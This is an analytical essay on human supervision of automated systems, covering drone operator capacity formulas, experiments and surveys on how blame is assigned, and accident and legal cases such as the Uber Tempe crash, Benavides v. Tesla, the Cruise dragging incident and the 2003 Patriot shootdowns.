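The proposed American drone rule leaves the number of aircraft per coordinator to depend on the system and the work. Engineers have a simple way to estimate such a number, called fan-out, which the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed in the early 2000s. It needs two measurements. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to deal with it when it does want attention. Then

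vehicles per operator = *NT* / *IT* + 1.

If a drone can fly unattended for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can handle 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 drones. While the first drone flies by itself, the operator has time to help nine others for a minute each.

The formula assumes that she turns to each drone the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (*WT*):

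vehicles per operator = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

With one minute of waiting, the figure falls to 9 / (1 + 1) + 1 = 5.5, so she can manage five drones. A drone may wait because she is busy with another, needs a moment to remember what it was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In the simulations, waiting reduced the predicted number of vehicles an operator could manage by up to 67%, and failing to notice was the main cause. Even when the aircraft acted by themselves and the operator stepped in only when something went wrong, the number fell by 36%.

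Under the second formula, one employee can supervise the company's twenty drones only if each drone can fly unattended for 19 × 2 = 38 minutes, assuming each intervention takes a minute and each drone waits a minute for it. That is longer than many delivery flights, so the company would have to use drones that hardly ever need help.

Even a company that passes this test may have too few staff on a bad day, because the formula uses averages and problems often affect the whole fleet at once. If a gust front crosses the town and all twenty drones need a minute of attention, the last one waits 19 minutes. Staffing should therefore depend on the worst plausible few minutes, and on whether a drone can wait safely in the air or land somewhere empty. Neglect times measured in calm weather will greatly overstate how long a drone can be left unattended in these conditions.

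People can supervise many more machines by directing them as a group instead of individually. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran field trials of swarms in its OFFSET programme. At the final exercise, in 2021, one team's commander directed a swarm of about 100 drones and ground robots around an army training site built to resemble a town. The commander chose a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and software decided which vehicles would carry it out and how.

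Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the commander's workload from body sensors and other measurements. The estimate frequently exceeded their threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. They conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of this size.

Completing the mission is too easy a test of whether a commander can be responsible for what each robot does. A swarm of 100 can still surround a building if three robots get stuck, and the commander needn't notice. But somebody has to notice if one armed robot aims at a bystander. The trials support the idea that one person can give sensible orders to a large swarm, but they don't show that she could veto a single bad act, so any protection for the bystander would have to come from limits in the software. The workload results also come from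 one team's commander, who was trained on that team's own system, whereas a brigade would have to use whoever was on duty.

### Comparing approval with a veto

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared people doing the same job in different roles in a 2002 study for the US Air Force, *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles*. Twelve people each supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft searching for targets. They controlled the aircraft manually, approved the computer's proposals, or let the computer go ahead unless they stopped it. The computer's advice was always right for half of the participants and right 95% of the time for the others.

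Approval had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and the veto. This directly supports the human-in-the-loop model, but the study was very small and used at most four aircraft, few enough for an operator to consider each proposal. The review-time arithmetic suggests that the advantage would shrink as the number of aircraft grows, and that an operator with a hundred aircraft would have time to do little more than click to approve each proposal.

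Cowen and Williams (2021) also favour approval in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO-accredited air power centre. They think that approval, which they call "management by consent", keeps people engaged, whereas "management by exception" leaves them passive. They do not favour approval when there is almost no time to respond, as in defence against hypersonic missiles. The essay reports no experiment of its own, and they treat the choice between the two roles as an open question.

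The supervisory model relies mainly on setting good limits beforehand, not on approval or a veto. None of the experiments described here had a group that did only that. A fair test could divide trained drone staff into three groups with the same simulated fleet and the same total hours of work. One group would approve every landing, another would watch with an abort button, and the third would set limits before the flights and read the logs afterwards. The researchers would then introduce unannounced faults and count injuries, late parcels and unnecessary aborts.

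The result would probably depend on the faults. If people who set limits foresee a type of accident, they can prevent it on every future flight, while someone looking at a landing may notice a child's paddling pool that nobody thought to mention in the rules. A fourth group that set limits and approved only the landings near people might do better than the other three.

### Trained crews and rare failures

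In real work, machines fail much less often than in experiments. Half of the advice in the aircraft study was wrong, and someone who keeps seeing bad advice has good reason to look closely, unlike an approver whose machine has been right for six months. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Experiments may therefore underestimate how often people miss a very reliable machine's errors, although such a machine also makes fewer errors to miss.

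People can also perform worse in experiments than they would at work. Someone earning a few dollars for an online task has little reason to concentrate, while a nurse or a drone pilot who loses concentration could hurt somebody. Real crews train for months and know how their machine tends to fail. They can also ask a colleague for a second opinion, whereas most of the studies above tested one person at a time. But crews also get tired, copy each other's mistakes and come under pressure from managers, and a twelve-minute survey doesn't capture those problems either.

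Testing real crews directly takes a very long time. To show with 95% confidence that its staff miss fewer than 1% of dangerous faults, a company would need them to catch about 300 in a row. If a dangerous fault occurs once in every 1,000 hours of flying, that would take about 300,000 hours.

Airports face the same problem with weapons in luggage, and many deal with it by inserting false images of guns and knives into the X-rays their staff see at work. A drone company could occasionally show its employee a simulated drift, without warning, and record whether she aborts, while the real drone continues safely. This would test her on the screen she normally uses, late in a shift as well as at the start. She would also see faults more often than they really occur, which may keep her more alert, so the company would have to keep running the simulations for the results to remain valid.

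## Surveys and vignette studies on who is blamed

Even if nobody could have caught a fault in the time available, the public or a jury may blame the person monitoring the system. Researchers study this with vignettes, which are short invented stories about an accident. They write several versions that differ in one detail, give each participant a version at random, and ask how much blame each party deserves. For example, half the participants might read that a drone company's employee was watching one drone when it hit a pedestrian, while the other half read that she was watching twenty. If the second group blames her less, the number of drones is probably the reason.

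Results also depend on how the question is asked. Some researchers ask participants to rate each party separately from 0 to 100, so everyone can get a high score. Others ask them to divide 100% among the parties, as many American juries do, so one party's share can rise only if another's falls. People can also answer differently when asked who should pay rather than who is to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

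### Cars that a person and a machine drive together

The best-known experiments are in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020). In the first, 786 Americans read about cars with a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In one story, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup swerved the car into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup heavily, whether or not it was human.

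In the other story, the main driver headed towards a pedestrian, the backup did nothing, and the car killed her. Both drivers had made a mistake, but a machine got less blame if it shared the car with a person. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), gives the average ratings, which combine blame with responsibility for causing the death:

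| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A machine's blame rating was 11 to 15 points lower when its partner was a human driver, but the driver's own rating hardly changed.

A second study, with 779 people, added an ordinary car and a fully automated one, and asked participants to rate the human and either the car or its manufacturer. When a fully automated car failed to swerve, the car or manufacturer received an average rating of 75.6. This fell to 59.5 if a human backup had also failed, and to 48.5 if the human was the main driver. The passenger in the fully automated car was rated 33, although she had no part in the driving.

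Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient towards manufacturers when both drivers make mistakes, and suggest that national safety rules may have to correct for this. But the difference between participants' ratings of the human and the machine shrank as their studies became more realistic. Participants rated the human about 17 points higher in the first two studies, 11 points higher in a study of 375 people that used imitation newspaper articles, and only 2.6 points higher when the polling company YouGov repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans.

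As a rough guide, if jurors converted these ratings into shares of fault, the human would get about 58% in the first study and 51% in the last. Every car in the two newspaper studies had a human driver, so those studies can't show whether a human's presence protects the manufacturer. The evidence on that question comes from the first two studies, whose participants earned 50 cents or less on an online job site.

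Findings differ on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. In Awad and Levine's second study, a human driving alone who failed to swerve scored 75.7, almost the same as the fully automated car. But in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes, in both simple and complex situations. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no difference in three studies of driving, medicine and military decisions, with 628 participants. In its stories, a person and a machine acted independently, and participants blamed whichever had broken a norm.

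One possible explanation is that people blame a machine less than a person only when the two are supposed to supervise each other's work, but the stories differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Whether people excuse someone who could not react

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people consider the driver's ability to react when assigning blame. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself for a long time and then signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed, and the car crashed. In one version the driver had been watching the road. In the others the driver had been distracted, for a short or long time, by the car's entertainment system or by daydreaming.

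Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's on a 100-point scale, and they thought that less aware drivers were less able to take over and avoid the crash. But they blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, and they blamed daydreamers as much as drivers who had chosen to read the news. They blamed the manufacturer about 56 points less than the driver, and no more when the driver was less able to act.

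People may have treated distraction as a fault in itself, which could have cancelled out any sympathy for the driver. The estimate is also imprecise, so a 50-point drop in the driver's perceived ability might still reduce blame by as much as 11 points.

Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people blamed the vehicle or manufacturer more if the driver had no steering wheel, pedals or other way to override the automation. People therefore seem to care more about whether a control exists than whether anyone could use it in time. If so, a drone company could protect its reputation by giving an overloaded employee an abort button. She would then be what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs blame for a system's failure.

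*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) comes closer to testing the two models. In its scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. In the first experiment, 260 people read that a nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no control once it was running. Participants' ratings of the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board were almost the same whether the nurse approved decisions or only monitored them. All three ratings changed when she had no control, especially hers. The public may therefore care much less than lawyers and engineers do about the difference between approving decisions and being able to veto them.

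A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. When it didn't, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they didn't blame the nurse any less, even though the nurse had no way of spotting the error. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. Participants seem to have treated poor design as an additional fault, which fits Baum and colleagues' view that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

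Neither study covers a case like that of the approver who had only five seconds and a red icon to go on. The distracted drivers had partly caused their own difficulty, whereas his employer had set the time limit and chosen what he could see. A better test would vary whether the approver has five seconds or five minutes and whether he sees an icon or live video, and would tell participants who made those choices. Researchers could ask the same questions about a remote supervisor and the fleet company that employs her, since none of the studies described here includes them.

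### Who gets the machine's share

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens when people want to blame a machine but the law doesn't allow it. They recruited 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The jurors then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the blame again.

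Three of them had given identical first answers about the leaked manuscript, but revised them in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Juror who raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Juror who blamed the victim and user more | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

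These choices can affect compensation, because many American states deduct the victim's own share of fault from the award. If the loss was $100,000, the last juror's change would cut the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or user. But many of these jurors had just scaled up their earlier percentages. Only 26 of the 95 answers that could be scaled this way gave the victim or user more than a proportional increase. The 73% figure is the right one to use only if the company should absorb all of the AI's fault. Nguyen and colleagues give reasons for that view, including that an employer normally pays for its employees' negligence, but they don't fully endorse it.

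The same rule makes the problem less serious with a drone company than with a carmaker. If a jury blames the employee at the screen for the machine's failure, her employer will usually still have to pay. If it blames the driver of a level 2 car, the manufacturer pays less, at least where each defendant owes only its own share.

### Blame for military decisions

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, adapted Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers into a vignette for participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the vignette, a general sends the aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot that bombs the soldiers is either an experienced human or an AI that makes its own decisions. The 307 participants included in the analysis judged the bombing equally wrong in both cases. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but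 their average rating of the AI's responsibility was still above the midpoint of the scale. Sparrow had expected people to be reluctant to hold a machine morally responsible.

Participants held the general who sent the AI more responsible than a general who sent a human pilot, but less responsible than the pilot who dropped the bomb. Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse commanders who work with machines, but their results show this only in comparison with the pilot.

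A human pilot therefore protected the general from some blame, much as a human driver did for the carmaker. But the pilot in the story had full control and chose to commit a war crime, so an approver who trusts a wrong icon might not protect the general as much.

The results were in the same direction in all three countries. The difference between the human and AI pilots was about twice as large in Germany as in the United States, though this could be due to chance. Americans and Germans clearly held the general responsible only when he had sent the AI, while Japanese participants did so in both cases. All three countries are rich democracies, so the agreement may not extend far beyond such countries. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that found more support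 for such weapons in China, but the experiment did not measure blame.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative sample of Americans. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone operator less as the machine became more autonomous. In the hospital study, by contrast, it made little difference whether the nurse approved decisions or only monitored them. The drone experiments covered the whole range from human to machine control, which may explain why the results differ. They concern blame for the operator, so they don't show whether commanders or manufacturers are blamed more.

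In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) used a dilemma rather than a mistake. An AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot must either attack a terrorist compound and risk a child's life, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Malle and Scheutz (2021) later reviewed research on life-and-death decisions in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* and report that many people are willing to judge machines morally and think machines should follow the same norms as humans. We can learn from these findings what people want a weapon to do, but much less about whom they would blame if it destroyed a tractor by mistake.

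Officers' views matter because members of the armed forces decide guilt in many American courts-martial. But published surveys of officers seem to focus on trust more than blame. For example, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. Officers might be more forgiving of an approver than civilians are, because they know the pressure she was under, or less forgiving, because they expect her to refuse a doubtful strike.

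### From a questionnaire to a jury

Survey respondents read a few undisputed facts and answer alone, while jurors hear lawyers and experts disagree, get instructions from a judge, and must discuss the case with each other. Awad and Levine accept that real accidents also involve emotional details and press coverage that could change people's reactions.

Nguyen and colleagues made their experiment more like a trial by teaching participants simple legal tests for fault. They later showed participants how the percentages of fault they had assigned would translate into money, including under rules where a small change in fault could cost the victim all compensation or make one defendant pay for everything. Participants rarely changed their percentages enough to cross such a threshold. This suggests their views on fault are fairly stable, at least before they hear opposing arguments.

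These ratings can help a lawyer or regulator predict how people will react to evidence. If jurors respond as the participants in the hospital study did, a lawyer who shows that an approver had only five seconds may persuade them to blame the approver's employer more, but not to blame the approver less. The ratings can't settle who deserves blame. Beckers and colleagues think a driver's responsibility should fall with her ability to act, and even if every participant disagreed, that would not weaken their argument.

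## Accident investigations, inquiries and trials

Safety investigators, prosecutors and civil courts can examine the same accident and fault different people. Investigators try to prevent future accidents, prosecutors have to prove that someone committed a crime, and civil courts decide who has to pay. In the United States, lawyers may not use the federal safety board's accident reports as evidence in a claim for damages.

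### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed, so she was "on the loop".

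The official account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The main events took less than seven seconds:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
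| Over the next 4 seconds | The software reclassifies her several times, and each time it discards her earlier movements when predicting her path |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second pause |
| 0.2 seconds before | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
| Impact | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| Less than a second after | Vasquez brakes |

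The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the investigation, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake sharply for no reason, so they had the software wait one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. If the car had braked hard 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit Herzberg, but at perhaps 15 to 25 mph, by a rough calculation.

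Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Business Insider's *The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian*, the company relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its braking system switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17.

The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any operator to use, but the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 57 to 77 metres to stop, a distance the car covered in three to four seconds. To stop in time, Vasquez therefore had to notice Herzberg within about two seconds of the radar detecting her.

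Bus & Motorcoach News reported that a camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking away from the road, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages on a second phone.

The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed three contributing faults at Uber:

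- The company had not assessed the risks of its testing properly.
- It did not oversee its operators effectively.
- It had no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that usually works.

The board attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber had no safety division or safety manager for its test programme. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The board also named Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

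Vasquez's distraction comes first on this list, but Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first. The board directed most of its recommendations at organisations. For example, it asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA (2020) quotes this request in its reply.

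### One operator in court

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed amount less than two weeks after the crash. Arizona's governor had already suspended the company's testing in the state.

The criminal case took five years. The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai county attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She did not explain why in her short letter. She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driving seat would or should have seen, and returned the case to Maricopa County.

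Polk decided this eight months before the safety board adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture. Those findings might not have changed her mind. Arizona courts can convict a company of a serious crime if, for example, a senior manager recklessly tolerated it, but a prosecutor would have had to show what particular managers knew. Uber's managers seldom watched the recordings that could have shown them operators looking at their phones, and poor supervision of this kind can make a company harder to prosecute because its managers know less.

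A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty and Uber had settled, no trial examined how Uber supervised its operators.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system may absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas an operator who takes the blame protects the system at their own expense. Elish defines a moral crumple zone as a case in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over what the system did.

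One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled a working aircraft. Most accounts emphasised the pilots' mistakes. Elish also considers how years of automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at cruising altitude, and how suddenly they had to take over.

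The Tempe case fits the two parts of her definition unevenly. The first part is limited control. Vasquez had no control over the classification software, the pause or the disabled brakes, and the alarm was useless to her. But she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and, if she was looking, enough time. It also matters how much of her inattention was her own doing. Vigilance experiments suggest that almost anyone would have watched less closely after 19 uneventful minutes, and the board called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. However, the experiments don't excuse streaming a programme when she was supposed to be watching the road.

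The second part of Elish's idea is misattributed blame. Vasquez was the only person convicted over a death to which several of Uber's decisions had contributed. However, the safety board did not misattribute blame, since it described Uber's faults at length, and the court did not wrongly convict Vasquez, who admitted to endangering someone. Elish's idea therefore describes the outcome of the prosecutions better than it describes Vasquez's own conduct.

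It would help to know how other operators behaved. If most of them looked at their phones as often as Vasquez did, replacing her would hardly have made Herzberg safer, and the fault lay mainly in how the job was set up. If Vasquez was unusual, Uber failed by not noticing and removing her. A manager could have found out which was true by watching a few hours of recordings.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

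In a later case, a Florida jury divided the fault for a death between a driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so he had to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

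The junction had a stop sign and a flashing red light, and McGee could have stopped if he had looked up. He was also pressing the accelerator, which prevented Autopilot's cruise control from braking. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented it.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let Autopilot work on roads it wasn't meant for, had done too little to check that drivers were watching, and had encouraged people to trust it too much. These complaints concern operating limits, monitoring and training, all parts of a supervisory architecture. McGee told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much.

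On 1 August 2025 the jury found that the car was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. It assessed the compensation at about $129 million and divided the fault as follows:

| | Share of fault | Share of compensation | Punitive damages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McGee | 67% | $86.4 million | None |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million |

Tesla therefore bore a third of the fault but owed about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. McGee had settled with the victims before the trial and was not a defendant, so his 67% share of the fault mainly reduced the compensatory damages Tesla owed. According to WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, this was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

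The verdict only loosely matches the surveys on shared driving, in which respondents blamed the manufacturer less when there was a human driver. The jury assigned more of the fault to the driver, but it also punished the company far more heavily than any survey had asked about. One jury's verdict doesn't show how others would decide, and this jury heard three weeks of evidence specifically about Tesla.

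In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry on the case dated 9 July, so the award is not final.

Business groups have filed arguments supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasises that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages are for the company's own conduct, which the driver's fault does not excuse. The foundation's more serious argument is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

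The Chamber of Commerce also objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. Companies do need to know in advance what the law expects of them. But if common practice determined liability, every manufacturer could keep weak driver monitoring as long as its competitors did the same.

The case also shows how much such cases depend on records. Tesla had said it could not find the detailed data the car sent it just after the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered a copy from the car's own computer. Victims with less money might never have seen the data. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden the data on purpose.

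### The Cruise taxi in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran taxis with nobody in the driving seat. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, then drove away. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which braked but ran over her and stopped.

In a second error, the taxi's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over. The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) along the road before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

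Long before the crash, engineers had written the rule that made the taxi pull over, and the car applied it within seconds without a human decision. Exponent, an engineering firm working for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. Human approval suits this situation because a car that has just stopped after hitting something can usually wait. A rule that required a remote employee to look at the cameras before the car moved again might have prevented the second injury.

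California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise managers had shown officials a video of the crash without telling them that the taxi had dragged the woman, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but no proof that anyone had meant to deceive them.

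The company then faced these penalties:

| Who imposed it | Amount | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| Federal road safety regulator, 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice, 2024 | $500,000 | A false report that could have influenced a federal investigation |

All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials afterwards, not for the dragging itself. Failing in its duty to explain what had happened hurt the company more than the crash alone might have. Cruise also recalled 950 cars to change the software and reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. Its chief executive resigned, nine other managers lost their jobs, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

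Cruise's car had no driver, which removed the most obvious person to prosecute. But Cruise's treatment of the regulators explains much of what followed, and Uber also lost its permission to test in Arizona, even though its car in Tempe had an operator. The two cases differ in too many ways to show whether Cruise bore the consequences because it had no operator to blame.

### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft, 2003

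During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April they hit an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, but no one was hurt.

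The Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radar missile. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered weapons worldwide. The Tornado's electronic identification signal had probably failed without the crew knowing, and the Patriot battery didn't have the codes for a second type of signal. Its communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only through another unit.

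The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their screen gave them little reason to doubt the computer. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them too little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

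In the second shootdown, an order had an effect that the officer who gave it did not expect. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), commanders had put the launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. When a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, an officer ordered it to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so its interceptors launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The reported ballistic missile did not exist, and the interceptors shot down the F/A-18.

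The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own study in 2005. It found that Patriots had performed well against ballistic missiles, but identified three weaknesses:

1. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly.
2. Batteries had too little contact with each other and with other sensors, so a crew could not easily check what its own radar showed.
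3. The operating procedures were largely automatic, and crews learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but there were only nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 allied flights.

The board pointed out that the 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If a system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, it will make three such mistakes, on average, in three million. Testing would be unlikely to reveal an error rate that low.

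The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would also require changes to the software, displays and training. This supports the human-in-the-loop model, but only when combined with these other changes. Requiring human approval did not prevent the Tornado shootdown, because the battery's crew approved the launch. They needed a working identification system, a second source of information and practice in questioning the computer. Neither published report recommended punishing them.

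### Claims about Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published an investigation into the war in Gaza by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that an AI-based system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, mostly of low rank.

These officers said that approving a target often took about 20 seconds and that the main check was whether the person was a man. One said he approved dozens of targets a day and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". They said that an internal check of a sample had found Lavender wrong in about 10% of cases, and that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

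The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the conditions in international law and the army's own rules, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm from each strike.

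If the officers' account is accurate, the approvers were in much the same position as the man with the red icon. Checking that a target is male would catch some mistakes, such as a phone that a militant's wife was using, but not a man with a similar name or a civil defence worker whose pattern of calls resembled a militant's.

If the army's account is accurate, an analyst examined the underlying intelligence before each strike, and the 20 seconds were at most one step in a longer process. Both accounts could be partly true, since the rules may require a careful check that people don't carry out under pressure. The army has not published records of who opened which file and for how long, which would do much to settle the dispute.

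### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials said that more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren.

The published official findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reported in September that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces were responsible. The mission found that the building was clearly identifiable as a school and found no evidence of military use. According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, but did not keep its targeting information up to date or adequately verify it.

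The experts also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The error was therefore the attackers' mistaken belief about the building before they fired, not a missile that missed the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound.

The reported findings don't name the person who put the school on the target list, those who reviewed it or the officer who approved the strike. The mission called the American conduct reckless and more than negligent, and concluded that it amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. International courts have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough for guilt. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. The mission's findings are not binding, and the US government rejects them.

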